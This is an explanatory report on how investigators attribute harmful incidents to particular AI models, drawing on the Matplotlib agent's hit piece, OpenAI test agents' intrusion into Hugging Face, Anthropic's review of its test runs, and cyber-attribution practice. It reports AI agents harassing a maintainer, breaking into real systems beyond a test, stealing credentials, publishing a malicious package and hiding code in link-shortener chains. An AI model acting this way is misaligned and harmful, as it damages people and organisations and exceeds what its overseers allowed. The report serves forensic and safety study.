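# Evidence and confidence in attributing a harmful incident to a specific AI model

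## What it means to attribute an incident to an AI model

Attributing an incident to an AI model means making a reasoned claim, with a stated confidence, that a particular model was behind a harmful event. The claim often also names the company that trained the model or the person who was using it. Developers make such claims about their own products, and victims make them about attackers. Regulators, police forces and courts may then have to act on them. Attribution became more pressing once language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, began to work as agents that browse the web, write and run code, send messages and publish text with little supervision. An agent can do all of this under an invented account name, and the account may not reveal which model is writing.

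The everyday version, "which AI did it?", runs several questions together. An investigator may have a firm answer to one of them and nothing at all on the next:

- Was an AI system involved? People pass off machine text as their own, and occasionally do the reverse.
- Which model was it? A model is a very large file of numbers, its parameters or weights, which training has set and which turn an input into an output. Models come in families (Claude, GPT, Gemini) and each family has versions. Anyone who trains a version further on their own data gets a fine-tune, which may behave quite differently from the original.
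- In which harness was it running? The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, passes it instructions and carries out its actions.
- Who developed it? The developer is the organisation that trained the model. With a fine-tune there may be two.
- Who deployed it? The deployer is the organisation or person that put the model to use in a product, a service or a test.
- Who was operating it? The operator is the person or group giving the system its instructions at the time. If a bank puts a chatbot on its website, the bank is the deployer and the customer typing to it is the operator.
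- Did its conduct cause the harm? A model can be present at an incident without making any difference to it, and the law has its own tests of causation.

*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for keeping records of groups of AI agents, divides attribution more coarsely into what happened, what caused it and who is accountable. Even with good records, the causal question can be hard to answer because of what the paper calls "attribution laundering", in which a harmful act spreads across so many interchangeable agents that removing any one of them would have changed nothing.

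### Why the answers come apart

A developer such as OpenAI keeps copies of the same weights on many servers. Each request comes with its own text, such as the deployer's standing instructions, the user's message and sometimes documents, and answering it does not change the weights. One person asking for a recipe and another asking for a phishing email may therefore be using the same model at the same time. Naming the model in such a case narrows the possible operators only to everyone who had access, which can mean many millions of people. Identifying the operator requires account and request records, which are held by the developer or by a deployer that resells access.

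The harness is separate from the model and can usually send its text to whichever model is chosen in its settings. One example is OpenClaw, a personal-agent harness that spread in early 2026. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page introducing the research lab's agents, lists one assistant that runs on Anthropic's Claude and others that run on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Identifying the harness is therefore very weak evidence of which model was used. An agent also keeps its name, accounts and memory files when its model is changed, so several models may have written what looks from outside like the words of one continuous character.

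Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model without the developer's knowledge. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer handles every request and can log it, search the logs later and close an account. When someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer, the developer receives no requests and has no logs to search. It may still be correct that a given company trained the model, but the company can neither identify the user nor confirm that the use took place.

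### The Matplotlib incident

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun to offer a small performance improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library maintained by volunteers. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, turned it down. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, and he had written up that task to give beginners a way into the project. The agent replied with a link to its blog, where it had published an attack of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026), a series of posts on his own blog, followed the search for whoever was behind the attack.

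The harness was the easiest thing to guess. In his link blog entry *12th February 2026*, Willison (2026) pointed to the run of crustacean emoji on the account's profile, which fitted OpenClaw and its earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot. Emoji are weak evidence because anyone can add them, but the operator later confirmed that the harness was OpenClaw.

Establishing whether software was running the account took more work. Using a method that Robert Lehmann had sent him, Shambaugh pulled the account's GitHub activity and found that it continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack was posted eight hours into that period. Hardly anyone works like that by hand. Shambaugh also took the pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but this inference is weaker because an operator could type an instruction in a few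 seconds without leaving a trace on GitHub. A plot of the activity by time of day was less useful, because much of the activity was in response to other people and so probably followed the habits of American users.

Nobody established which model was involved. A commenter on Shambaugh's second post inferred from the emotional tone that it was "Qwen K2 Instruct", a name that appears to combine two companies' models, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi K2.

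Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent to write to him, anonymously if they liked, and to prove it by sending a unique key and posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This test can only show control of the account. Someone came forward as the operator in a statement on the agent's blog, which at least shows that they could publish there. They said that the agent ran in OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine, and that they switched between several models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. By this account, the operator was also the deployer. That person remained anonymous, and the model that wrote the attack remained unidentified. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports the switching between models, but it relies on the same statement, so it is not independent evidence.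 Since the text of the attack is public, a provider that had kept its logs could in principle have searched them for it, but Shambaugh had no way of knowing which provider to ask.

The operator's coming forward also did not settle how far they had directed the agent. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and said they sent the agent messages of five to ten words. One line of the denial, as posted, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing. OpenClaw agents take their personality from a plain-text file, SOUL.md, which both the operator and the agent can edit. Rathbun's copy contained the line "Don't stand down". The operator did not know when that line was added, so it is hard to say whose instruction it was, even with the file available.

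Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a person wrote it or prompted it by hand in a chat session. In favour of autonomy, he cited the speed of the research and writing, the strong marks of machine style, and the apostrophes, which are curly in the operator's statement but straight in the agent's posts. But the operator was unverifiable, might have made up the SOUL.md file, and could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours. Gizmodo thought the evidence pointed to a careless person who had directed the agent. Most of Shambaugh's technical evidence helps distinguish a machine author from a human one. It is much weaker evidence of whether the agent acted alone or followed an order, and on that question his 75% estimate depends heavily on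 the operator's own account.

### Choosing from a list, and choosing wrongly

An investigator who has only the text of an attack can try to identify the model with a closed-set or an open-set test. A closed-set test picks the best fit from a fixed list of candidates. If the list is Claude, GPT and Kimi, it will return one of those three even if the text came from Gemini. An open-set test can also return "none of these", as a good one would in this case. Most real incidents call for open-set identification because investigators seldom know that their list is complete. For example, it may omit a private fine-tune of an open-weight model.

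The false positive rate is how often a test identifies a model as the source when it was not. If a test for Claude's writing labels 20 of 1,000 posts by other models as Claude's, its false positive rate is 2%. Even at that low rate, the same test applied to 1,000 agent accounts, only ten of which use Claude, will wrongly attribute about 20 accounts to Claude and correctly attribute at most ten.

### Where the evidence lies

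Evidence on all these questions lies in three places. The victim may have server logs, messages or a public trail like Rathbun's. The developer or deployer may have records of requests and actions. The output may carry traces of its source in its wording or code. How much an investigator can conclude depends on which of these they can access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) organises the whole investigation process around this level of access.

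In this scheme, white-box access means access to the model's weights, training data and training records. Usually only the developer has this. Grey-box access covers the deployment, including prompts, logs, records of tool use and any store of documents the model draws on, but not the weights. The typical holder is a company that has built a product on someone else's model. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and timing. An outside regulator usually starts with this level of access, as Shambaugh did.

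In an invented case from Dehghantanha and Homayoun, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider traces the steering to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, a finding they grade as high confidence. The firm can show from its own logs that a suspect entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that its policy checks ran as configured, which they grade as medium confidence. The regulator can demonstrate the harmful pattern using a stand-in model, but it cannot tell whether the cause was the model or the inputs people gave it, and the provider has since updated the model, so they grade the regulator's finding as low confidence.

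The researchers based these grades on their own judgement about a hypothetical case, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their workflow across a body of real investigations. Everyone in the example also knows from the start which provider's model is involved, which Shambaugh did not know. The highest grade also goes to a party with a great deal to lose. *HANSARD* describes the general problem for groups of agents, where "the record is produced by the suspects".

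Delay makes attribution harder. The evidence closest to the event, such as the contents of chip memory or the full text the model was processing, may be lost when the request ends unless logging was on. The weights and training data last much longer but stay with the developer. A black-box investigator who tests the model a month later may be testing a different version under the same name. For this reason, Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact version, settings and context that produced it. They list it as a gap in current practice.

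### What the AI Incident Database records

Editors at the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms, have to decide what to enter under "developer" and "deployer" even when the evidence is this thin. They work from published sources and do not rule on whether every claim in them is true. Their manual, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines the developer as whoever built, trained, supplied or materially produced the technology, and the deployer as whoever selected, operated, implemented, authorised or intentionally used it. Both terms are broader than the ones above, since "developer" can include the maker of a harness and "deployer" includes the operator.

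An incident qualifies if at least one source supports the essential facts and the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The exact model need not be known. To establish that AI was involved, Atherton and McGregor look for a named system, an explicit admission, a technical description or a credible attribution, and they prefer primary documents such as court filings, regulators' notices and company disclosures. They tell editors not to infer a developer from writing style, as the Qwen guess does, or from how a system's output looks or how common the developer's products are.

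The AI Incident Database's entry on the Matplotlib attack, *Incident 1373*, lists OpenClaw and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as the alleged developers. It lists an "Unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun" and MJ Rathbun itself as deployers, and includes an "Unknown large language model" among the systems. OpenClaw and Moltbook did not train that model, so the entry could mislead anyone counting incidents by developer. Under the October 2026 edition of the manual, editors should avoid "Unknown" labels and instead enter a role that the evidence supports or leave out the specific name.

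Gaps like this are common. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, the developer is unknown for almost half of reported incidents. When a record does name a developer, the name may have come from that developer. For example, the AI Incident Database has an entry for July 2026 on OpenAI's report that its models had got into the production systems of Hugging Face, an AI company.

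## How the Hugging Face intrusion was traced to OpenAI's models

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an intruder spent several days inside the company's production systems, and another week passed before anyone worked out that the intruder was a group of agents running on OpenAI's models. Both companies later published accounts of their investigations, and outsiders recovered some of the agents' files, so there is much more evidence here than in the Matplotlib case.

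### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. The company's staff used a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline, separate real damage from decoys and list the credentials involved (the passwords, tokens and keys used to log in). The intruder had taken many thousands of steps over a weekend through a swarm of short-lived virtual machines, which is good evidence of automation.

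The log helped much less in finding out who was responsible. Hugging Face thought the agents were running in a harness made for security research, but did not know which model they used. The guess was close, since the agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the time. But, as with OpenClaw, even a correct guess about the harness could not have identified the model.

Hugging Face offered two hypotheses about the intruder's model. Either someone had jailbroken a hosted model, which means getting past its refusals with carefully chosen prompts, or they had used an open-weight model with no restrictions. These are the two usual reasons why a model might not refuse, and the intruder's model evidently had not. The company seems to have focused on refusals because of its own experience. When staff first gave the attack log to hosted models for analysis, the providers' safety filters blocked the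 requests, and staff had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the models that refused as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. OpenAI itself had reduced the models' refusals to measure the most they could do, and nobody had jailbroken them. Nobody had downloaded their weights either, and the model that did most of the work was an internal prototype that no customer could use. Hugging Face was right that the model was not refusing, but both of its explanations were wrong because they assumed that an outsider was misusing a model available to outsiders, and left out the possibility of a developer testing its own.

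This is the incomplete-list problem of closed-set identification. A comparison of writing or coding style would have had the same problem, because nobody outside OpenAI had samples from the prototype to compare with. An open-set test could at best have reported that none of the candidates matched.

Files that the agents left in two public repositories may have held a clue to the missing hypothesis. The AI security company HiddenLayer recovered them and reported in *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) that they included a tool for searching Hugging Face's systems for the names of a benchmark suite and the group that publishes its grading service. An ordinary thief has little reason to look for those names, so the search suggests someone taking a test, although universities, startups and government institutes run such tests as well as AI developers. HiddenLayer published on 31 July, when the answer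 was already public, so the clue is easier to see now than it would have been on 16 July.

### From a customer's question to a match

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a customer, and apparently as a possible victim, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates this contact to 17 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The written report is probably the better source for the date.

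At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about unusual use of login roles for Artifactory, a third-party program that OpenAI ran on its own servers to supply software packages to test machines. Staff linked the alert to ExploitGym runs and began stopping them that evening, but had no indication yet of any connection with Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the activity that set off the alert was aimed at OpenAI's own systems and played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, so the company found the intrusion while investigating this separate activity.

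The investigators then found that an earlier ExploitGym run had involved a file stored publicly with an outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The file led them to a single account there that the agents had been using for storage. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files preserved from that account. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials.

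Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident. It also reported that, during its investigation, it had found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account at Organization 1. OpenAI made the attribution public the next day.

### What each match adds

The credentials OpenAI's agents had acquired matched ones that Hugging Face's intruder had taken. OpenAI said only that this match made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident. More than one party can hold the same stolen credential, and HiddenLayer found live credentials in the public repositories, where any visitor could have copied them. On this evidence alone, OpenAI's agents might have picked up credentials that somebody else had stolen. Hugging Face had also begun replacing credentials as a precaution, so a replaced credential was not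 necessarily a stolen one, though OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had detected an attacker taking these two. The match is more credible because OpenAI had picked out the credentials from its own files before it learned which ones Hugging Face had replaced, so it could not have chosen them to fit.

The hostname leads in the other direction, from Hugging Face's records back to OpenAI. A hostname is the name other machines use to address a particular server, and few outsiders would know the hostname of a company's internal server. But an OpenAI employee could have known it, as could a human intruder who had already broken into OpenAI's network and was attacking others from there. Someone who had learned the name could also have planted it to frame OpenAI. The hostname also identifies only a network, not a model. Hugging Face may well have had it in its logs on 16 July without realising whose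 it was.

Both investigations separately led to the same account at Organization 1. OpenAI found it through a file connected with its own test, and Hugging Face found it through the traces its intruder left. The account belonged to an uninvolved user whose login details had leaked into a public archive of pasted text. Anyone who found the leak could have used the account, so two unrelated intruders could in principle have done so in the same week.

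Each match therefore has an innocent explanation, but if the two companies were investigating unrelated incidents, all of these different explanations would have to be true at once. To use invented figures, if each match had a 1 in 100 chance of occurring between unrelated incidents, three independent matches would have a one in a million chance of occurring together.

The real matches were not fully independent, so they are weaker evidence than this multiplication suggests. OpenAI found the credentials inside the Organization 1 account, so a stranger who stumbled on the account would have had the credentials too. OpenAI also reports that the account held material relating to Artifactory, so the stranger might have found the hostname there. The three matches are a strong reason to investigate further, but someone who had read the account's contents and then attacked Hugging Face could conceivably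 have produced all of them.

OpenAI's records of its agents' actions make it hard to believe that a stranger carried out the attack. The technical report lists, to the minute, when the agents found Hugging Face credentials and what they did with them between 10 and 13 July, the same days that Hugging Face recorded its intruder at work. A stranger's attack would not have left matching actions in OpenAI's logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also notes that the agents' transcripts fit Hugging Face's report that it cut off the intruder's access on 13 July.

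Hugging Face and OpenAI kept separate logs, but they worked together from 20 July, and OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem. Their published accounts are therefore not independent, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than the agreement on 20 July between records the companies had not yet shared with each other.

### Dividing the activity between two models

The matches led to OpenAI's research network. OpenAI was the only source for the names of the models, and its account of them changed over five weeks. On 21 July it attributed the incident to a combination of models, "including" GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and a more capable model that it did not name. This wording left open whether other models were involved. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forlini that the company had mentioned two of the models in the combination, but did not say how many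 there were. On 28 July OpenAI added that the unnamed model was a research prototype, never intended for release. By 26 August it was attributing the incident to two models and described the prototype as the main driver. A shorter post from the same day, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the prototype Internal Model 1.

OpenAI attributes the main intrusion to Internal Model 1 and describes what individual GPT-5.6 Sol agents did. One checked that some leaked Hugging Face credentials worked and used them to create a repository. Another ran code on a Hugging Face machine by repeating a technique that had succeeded elsewhere. A third copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one, and a fourth read ten protected rows of a dataset used to test models. A fifth added a label to an existing repository at Organization 1.

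OpenAI needed to know which model was behind each agent to draw up a list like this, and Hugging Face could not have worked that out from its own logs. The agents shared credentials and techniques on an improvised message board, so an agent running on one model could use what an agent running on the other had found. A victim sees much the same activity when either model uses the same technique with the same credential.

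On 19 July, agents running on a third OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory. OpenAI does not count this model among those that intruded on Hugging Face, but an investigator who had only the key and the code might easily have attributed both episodes to one model.

METR estimated from transcripts supplied by OpenAI that about 95% of the agents involved ran on Internal Model 1 and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could not rule out a small contribution from other models. These shares of agents may differ from shares of the damage. Outsiders without the transcripts can check much less. They can query GPT-5.6 Sol, but the public version has safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the test. They cannot query Internal Model 1, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and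 METR could not query it either.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that Hugging Face had published lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's report was almost entirely prose and left out the prompt it had given the agents. In this report's terms, OpenAI was the developer, deployer and operator, so the prompt is the main evidence about its role as operator that has not been made public.

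OpenAI also has an interest in how blame is divided between its models, because it is better for the company if a prototype it has shut down was responsible than if a product it sells was. Nothing published suggests that OpenAI skewed the division, and METR's estimate supports it. Admitting that its models were involved was against OpenAI's interest, which makes the admission more credible, but this is much weaker support for the exact division between them.

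### Files the agents left in public

Outsiders have also examined what the agents left on public websites. HiddenLayer found the two repositories through its monitoring while the intrusion was under way. It catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them, with upload times spanning about eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July. HiddenLayer recorded those times before the incident was announced, so a hoaxer working from the news cannot have made the files.

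HiddenLayer's confidence in where the files came from rested on how it had collected them, and it acknowledged that examining the files could not independently establish their origin. The quality of the tools did not show who had built them either. Threat analysts conventionally grade an attacker by its best tool, but the agents had produced correctly built encryption and an eight-line credential stealer with almost no error handling within hours of each other.

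On 25 September, Swarm traces published a larger collection in *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. Three of its researchers work at the startup Parse. They learned on 11 September that OpenAI's internal agents had tried to use Parse's product in June, and began searching public tools that scan web links. One scan contained about a dozen links from a link-shortening service, each leading to a page with a fragment of encoded code and the identifier of the next link. When the researchers followed the links and joined the fragments, they got a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network. A second chain of links referred to OpenAI's internal Artifactory server.

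They then checked millions of addresses to collect the service's links from the period of the intrusion. Over two weeks, they decoded more than 80,000 payloads, their term for the reassembled scripts and other content. The agents had used hundreds of encoding formats. Some payloads were encrypted, and their keys appeared only in other chains, which is evidence that the chains belonged to the same group of agents.

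The initial connection to the incident rested on two references, one to the victim's network and one to OpenAI's server. This was weaker evidence in September than it would have been in July, because both companies had since published details that a forger could have used. The researchers therefore needed confirmation from someone with unpublished records. They told Hugging Face on 21 September, and it confirmed that the payloads duplicated material from its own investigation and that it had already revoked the credentials in them. It had known that the agents used link shorteners, but not about this list of links.

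Hugging Face's confirmation is a second match between separately held records, and it firmly ties the public files to the July intrusion. It does not independently identify OpenAI or either model, because Hugging Face could compare the files only with what the intruder had left behind. The investigators also started from what they already knew about OpenAI's agents. Swarm traces reports that the links stayed public for more than two months after the attack, and Hugging Face did not know about the list of links until the researchers reported it.

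### Anthropic's search of its own records

Hugging Face had records of the attack on its systems and was trying to identify the attacker. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records for victims it did not know about. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company started on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April.

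Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings on 30 July.

Anthropic could easily identify the models because it started from transcripts of its own tests. Claude Opus 4.7 was responsible for one incident, Claude Mythos 5 for another and an internal research model for the third. Finding the incidents was harder. They involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and if the reviewers missed an incident, a victim that hadn't noticed it would not correct them. It is therefore safest to treat three as a minimum.

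One of the incidents did trigger an outside organisation's defences. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. PyPI could remove the package without knowing who had made it, and Anthropic learned of the episode only from its own review.

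There is also less public evidence for these attributions than in the Hugging Face case. Anthropic has not published evidence that its transcripts match records a victim made independently. It promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and was discussing an outside review with METR.

METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. It cites an August disclosure by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, about unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing. An improvised message board is therefore poor evidence that the agents using it run on an OpenAI model.

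### If the developers had kept no records or stayed silent

If OpenAI had found the same evidence and said nothing, Hugging Face would still have had the hostname and the Organization 1 account in its records. It could have asked OpenAI about the hostname if it had recognised it, and it had already reported the incident to law enforcement. Outsiders might eventually have found the links that mention OpenAI's server, although the people who did find them were following up earlier reports about OpenAI's agents. This evidence could have supported a claim that the intruder had some connection with OpenAI's research network, but it would not have been enough to rule out a human attacker working through OpenAI's machines or to identify the model involved. Hugging Face might well have been left with its two original hypotheses.

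Staying silent would have been a gamble, though, since by 20 July Hugging Face had told OpenAI that it held the hostname.

Without records of its tests, OpenAI could still have recognised its own server's name, but it could not have shown that its agents, rather than someone else on its network, had taken the actions in Hugging Face's log. It also could not have divided those actions between two models, and METR would have had no transcripts to check.

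Keeping records was not enough by itself, either. OpenAI's systems held evidence of the intrusion from 13 July, but nobody there made the connection when Hugging Face announced the incident on 16 July or when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day. Making the connection took a separate alert, a set of credentials in an outside account and a routine request to replace them. Without the alert, OpenAI might have continued to see itself as a possible victim for some time.

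Hugging Face knew that it had an intruder, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached did not know they had one, so they had no reason to look for a culprit. If Anthropic had stayed silent, outsiders would have had no incident to investigate.

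## How cyber investigators name an attacker and state their confidence

Hugging Face learned who had attacked it largely because OpenAI searched its own records and came forward. Most hacking victims get no such help. Security companies and intelligence agencies have therefore developed ways to name attackers who don't come forward, usually criminal gangs or groups working for a government. Investigators collect traces of an intrusion, group intrusions that seem related, form rival hypotheses about who was behind them and test these against the evidence. They then state a judgement with a confidence level and decide how much to publish. In practice they move back and forth between these steps, since a new trace can revive a hypothesis they had dropped.

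Attribution can mean different things in cyber investigations too. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Herbert Lin distinguishes between attributing an attack to a machine, to the perpetrator who started the activity (often a person at a keyboard), and to the adversary ultimately responsible. Which one matters depends on the intended response. Identifying the machine is enough to block its traffic, but sanctions require knowing who is ultimately responsible. An AI model doesn't fit these categories well, because it can run on thousands of machines at once and can do the work of the person at the keyboard for many different adversaries.

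### Collecting indicators

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* in 2018. ODNI's *Cyber Threat Framework*, a web page that introduces the guide, describes it as a set of best practices with a simple rubric for cases where information is incomplete or contradictory. The guide has five kinds of indicator:

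- Tradecraft is the attacker's habitual behaviour, such as how they usually get in and what they do next.
- Infrastructure means the servers, addresses, domains and accounts that the attacker uses to deliver an attack or control it.
- Malware is the malicious software itself, including how its authors wrote and built it.
- Intent is what the attacker seems to want, judged from context such as a dispute between two governments.
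- External sources are reports and hypotheses from companies, journalists and academics.

The guide treats tradecraft as the most important of these because habits are harder to change than tools. Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* makes the same argument, and suggests asking how accurate each piece of evidence is and how exclusive it is to one actor. The hostname of OpenAI's internal server was strong evidence in terms of exclusivity, while the crustacean emoji on MJ Rathbun's profile was weak.

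*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) gives examples of the evidence investigators use to identify attackers. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers in 2014, they noted that the officers' control servers were active during business hours in Shanghai and went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. The Russian security company Kaspersky found Spanish slang in the Careto malware that it thought a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and the spying program Duqu, because the two shared key modules that were not widely available.

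Rid and Buchanan warn that working hours and language are both easy to fake. Mistakes are often better evidence. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that he also used to ask for technical help. His request for help gave an email address containing his real name. ODNI's guide credits almost all successful attributions to attackers' mistakes. Attribution therefore works best on careless attackers, and the public record of successes probably makes it look more reliable than it is against careful ones.

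### Grouping related activity

A single intrusion rarely provides enough evidence to name the attacker, so investigators look for similar ones. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a three-level framework for this in 2025.

The lowest level is an activity cluster, which normally needs at least two related events. Unit 42's example is a phishing email to one bank, an infection at another bank involving the same file, and a blog post linking that file to a suspected campaign. Analysts must write down why they think the events' connection is more than coincidence, but they don't need any idea who is responsible.

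A cluster can become a temporary threat group once Unit 42 is confident that a single actor is behind it. The team normally watches the activity for at least six months first, to avoid grouping unrelated opportunists. It also maps the evidence onto the Diamond Model, a standard scheme for describing an intrusion by its adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. The highest level, a named threat actor, requires high confidence, strong evidence from several reliable sources and multiple pieces of evidence for each of the Diamond Model's four parts. A review board drawn from several research teams checks the findings before a promotion.

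Naming an attacker can take years. Unit 42 described malware called Bookworm in 2015. In 2023 it assigned that activity to a cluster and linked it to a group called Stately Taurus, and in 2025 it completed the link between the malware and the group.

The Admiralty System gives each piece of evidence two grades. The first is for the reliability of the source, from A (reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if there is too little information to judge. The second is for the credibility of the information, from 1 (confirmed by other independent sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if there is no basis for a view. Unit 42 grades the two separately because a reliable source can pass on false information. Its own monitoring data starts at A, though analysts lower this if an intruder may have tampered with the logging. An IP address starts at 4, "doubtfully true", because one address can host many unrelated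 services and change hands quickly. An analyst might raise that grade after finding the address in the settings of malware that is communicating with its controller during a live case. Evidence graded A2 counts for much more than evidence graded C3.

Wilhoit and Falcone's 2025 conference presentation of the framework, *From clusters to actors*, describes the scoring as quantifiable and as a move beyond guesswork and intuition. Rid and Buchanan argue that no technical routine can calculate or quantify attribution, and that even the Diamond Model may imply more precision than it has. The disagreement is smaller in practice, because Unit 42's analysts can override any default score and people still make the final decision. Analysts have to write down their reasons for the scores, which makes a mistake easier to find later. But Unit 42 gives no figures for how often its attributions have turned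 out to be wrong, and it would struggle to produce them, since attackers rarely confirm who they are.

### Forming rival hypotheses at three levels

Rid and Buchanan divide the analysis into three levels. At the tactical level, analysts study how the intrusion worked technically. At the operational level, they combine those findings with other information to form competing hypotheses about the attack as a whole, including its design and the attacker's profile. At the strategic level, they assess who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from the tactical level to the strategic level, because a log can show how someone got in but rarely shows their motive.

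This is why the range of sources matters. In 1998, investigators discovered that foreign spies were taking data from the US Defense Department, NASA and other bodies, an operation that became known as Moonlight Maze. A military task force started with the digital evidence, then added intercepted communications and human sources. It also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. Few private companies could have drawn on such a range of sources. Rid and Buchanan report that the sources beyond the digital traces made it possible to attribute the breaches to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

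Investigators can also narrow the list of suspects by considering what an attack required. Whoever built Stuxnet needed detailed knowledge of one Iranian plant and probably a set of centrifuges of the same type to test on, which ruled out nearly everyone except a few governments.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015) requires US intelligence analysts to assess plausible alternatives. They must also state any assumption their argument depends on, explain what follows if it is wrong and, where appropriate, identify what evidence would change their minds. Hugging Face's staff assumed in both of their hypotheses that an outsider was responsible. If they had written that assumption down, a colleague might have asked what the evidence would look like if a developer were testing its own model.

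### Testing a hypothesis: Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disrupted the Games' website, Wi-Fi and ticketing. Researchers named it Olympic Destroyer. Within days, different companies found resemblances to earlier malware from North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups.

The most persuasive resemblance was in the Rich header, a small undocumented block that Microsoft's programming tools add to the Windows programs they build. It records which versions of the tools produced the program's parts, and few people look at it. Kaspersky found that the header in one Olympic Destroyer component exactly matched one from Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, and nothing else in its collection of clean and malicious files. Other similarities also suggested Lazarus, and Kaspersky's researchers at first concluded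 that Lazarus was responsible.

Kaspersky's researchers changed their minds about Lazarus after visiting an affected site in South Korea, where the attackers' methods and apparent motive did not fit the group. They then checked the program's header by hand against the program itself. The header indicated a program built with Visual C++ 6, which Microsoft released in 1998, but the program contained code from a much later version of Microsoft's tools, including a reference to mscoree.dll, a Windows component that did not exist in 1998. Someone had copied the header from a Lazarus file into the program. Kaspersky published this finding in March 2018. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over a series of attacks that included this one.

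The match had looked strong because it was exact and no other file in a very large collection would have triggered it. But almost all of those files had authors with no reason to fake a Rich header. A false positive rate measured on such files shows how often a match happens by accident, not how often someone will fake one. A rare and trusted trait is also the best one to forge. The same problem applies to any test that identifies an AI model by its style.

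Admiralty grades might not have caught the forgery either. The file really was on the victims' machines, so its source would have deserved an A, and the header agreed with other information pointing to Lazarus. The researchers exposed the forgery by finding a contradiction between two parts of the same file, which they looked for only because a different kind of evidence had made them suspicious.

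It is unclear how common such false flags are. Kevin Mandia, then chief executive of the security company Mandiant, suggested in SC Media's *Nation state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks* that governments may avoid them because they do not want everyone using them. US prosecutors allege that the GRU used one in 2018. A private person who makes one AI model imitate another has less reason than a government to worry about setting a precedent.

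### Stating confidence separately from probability

Directive 203 gives analysts a fixed vocabulary for how probable something is:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
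| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

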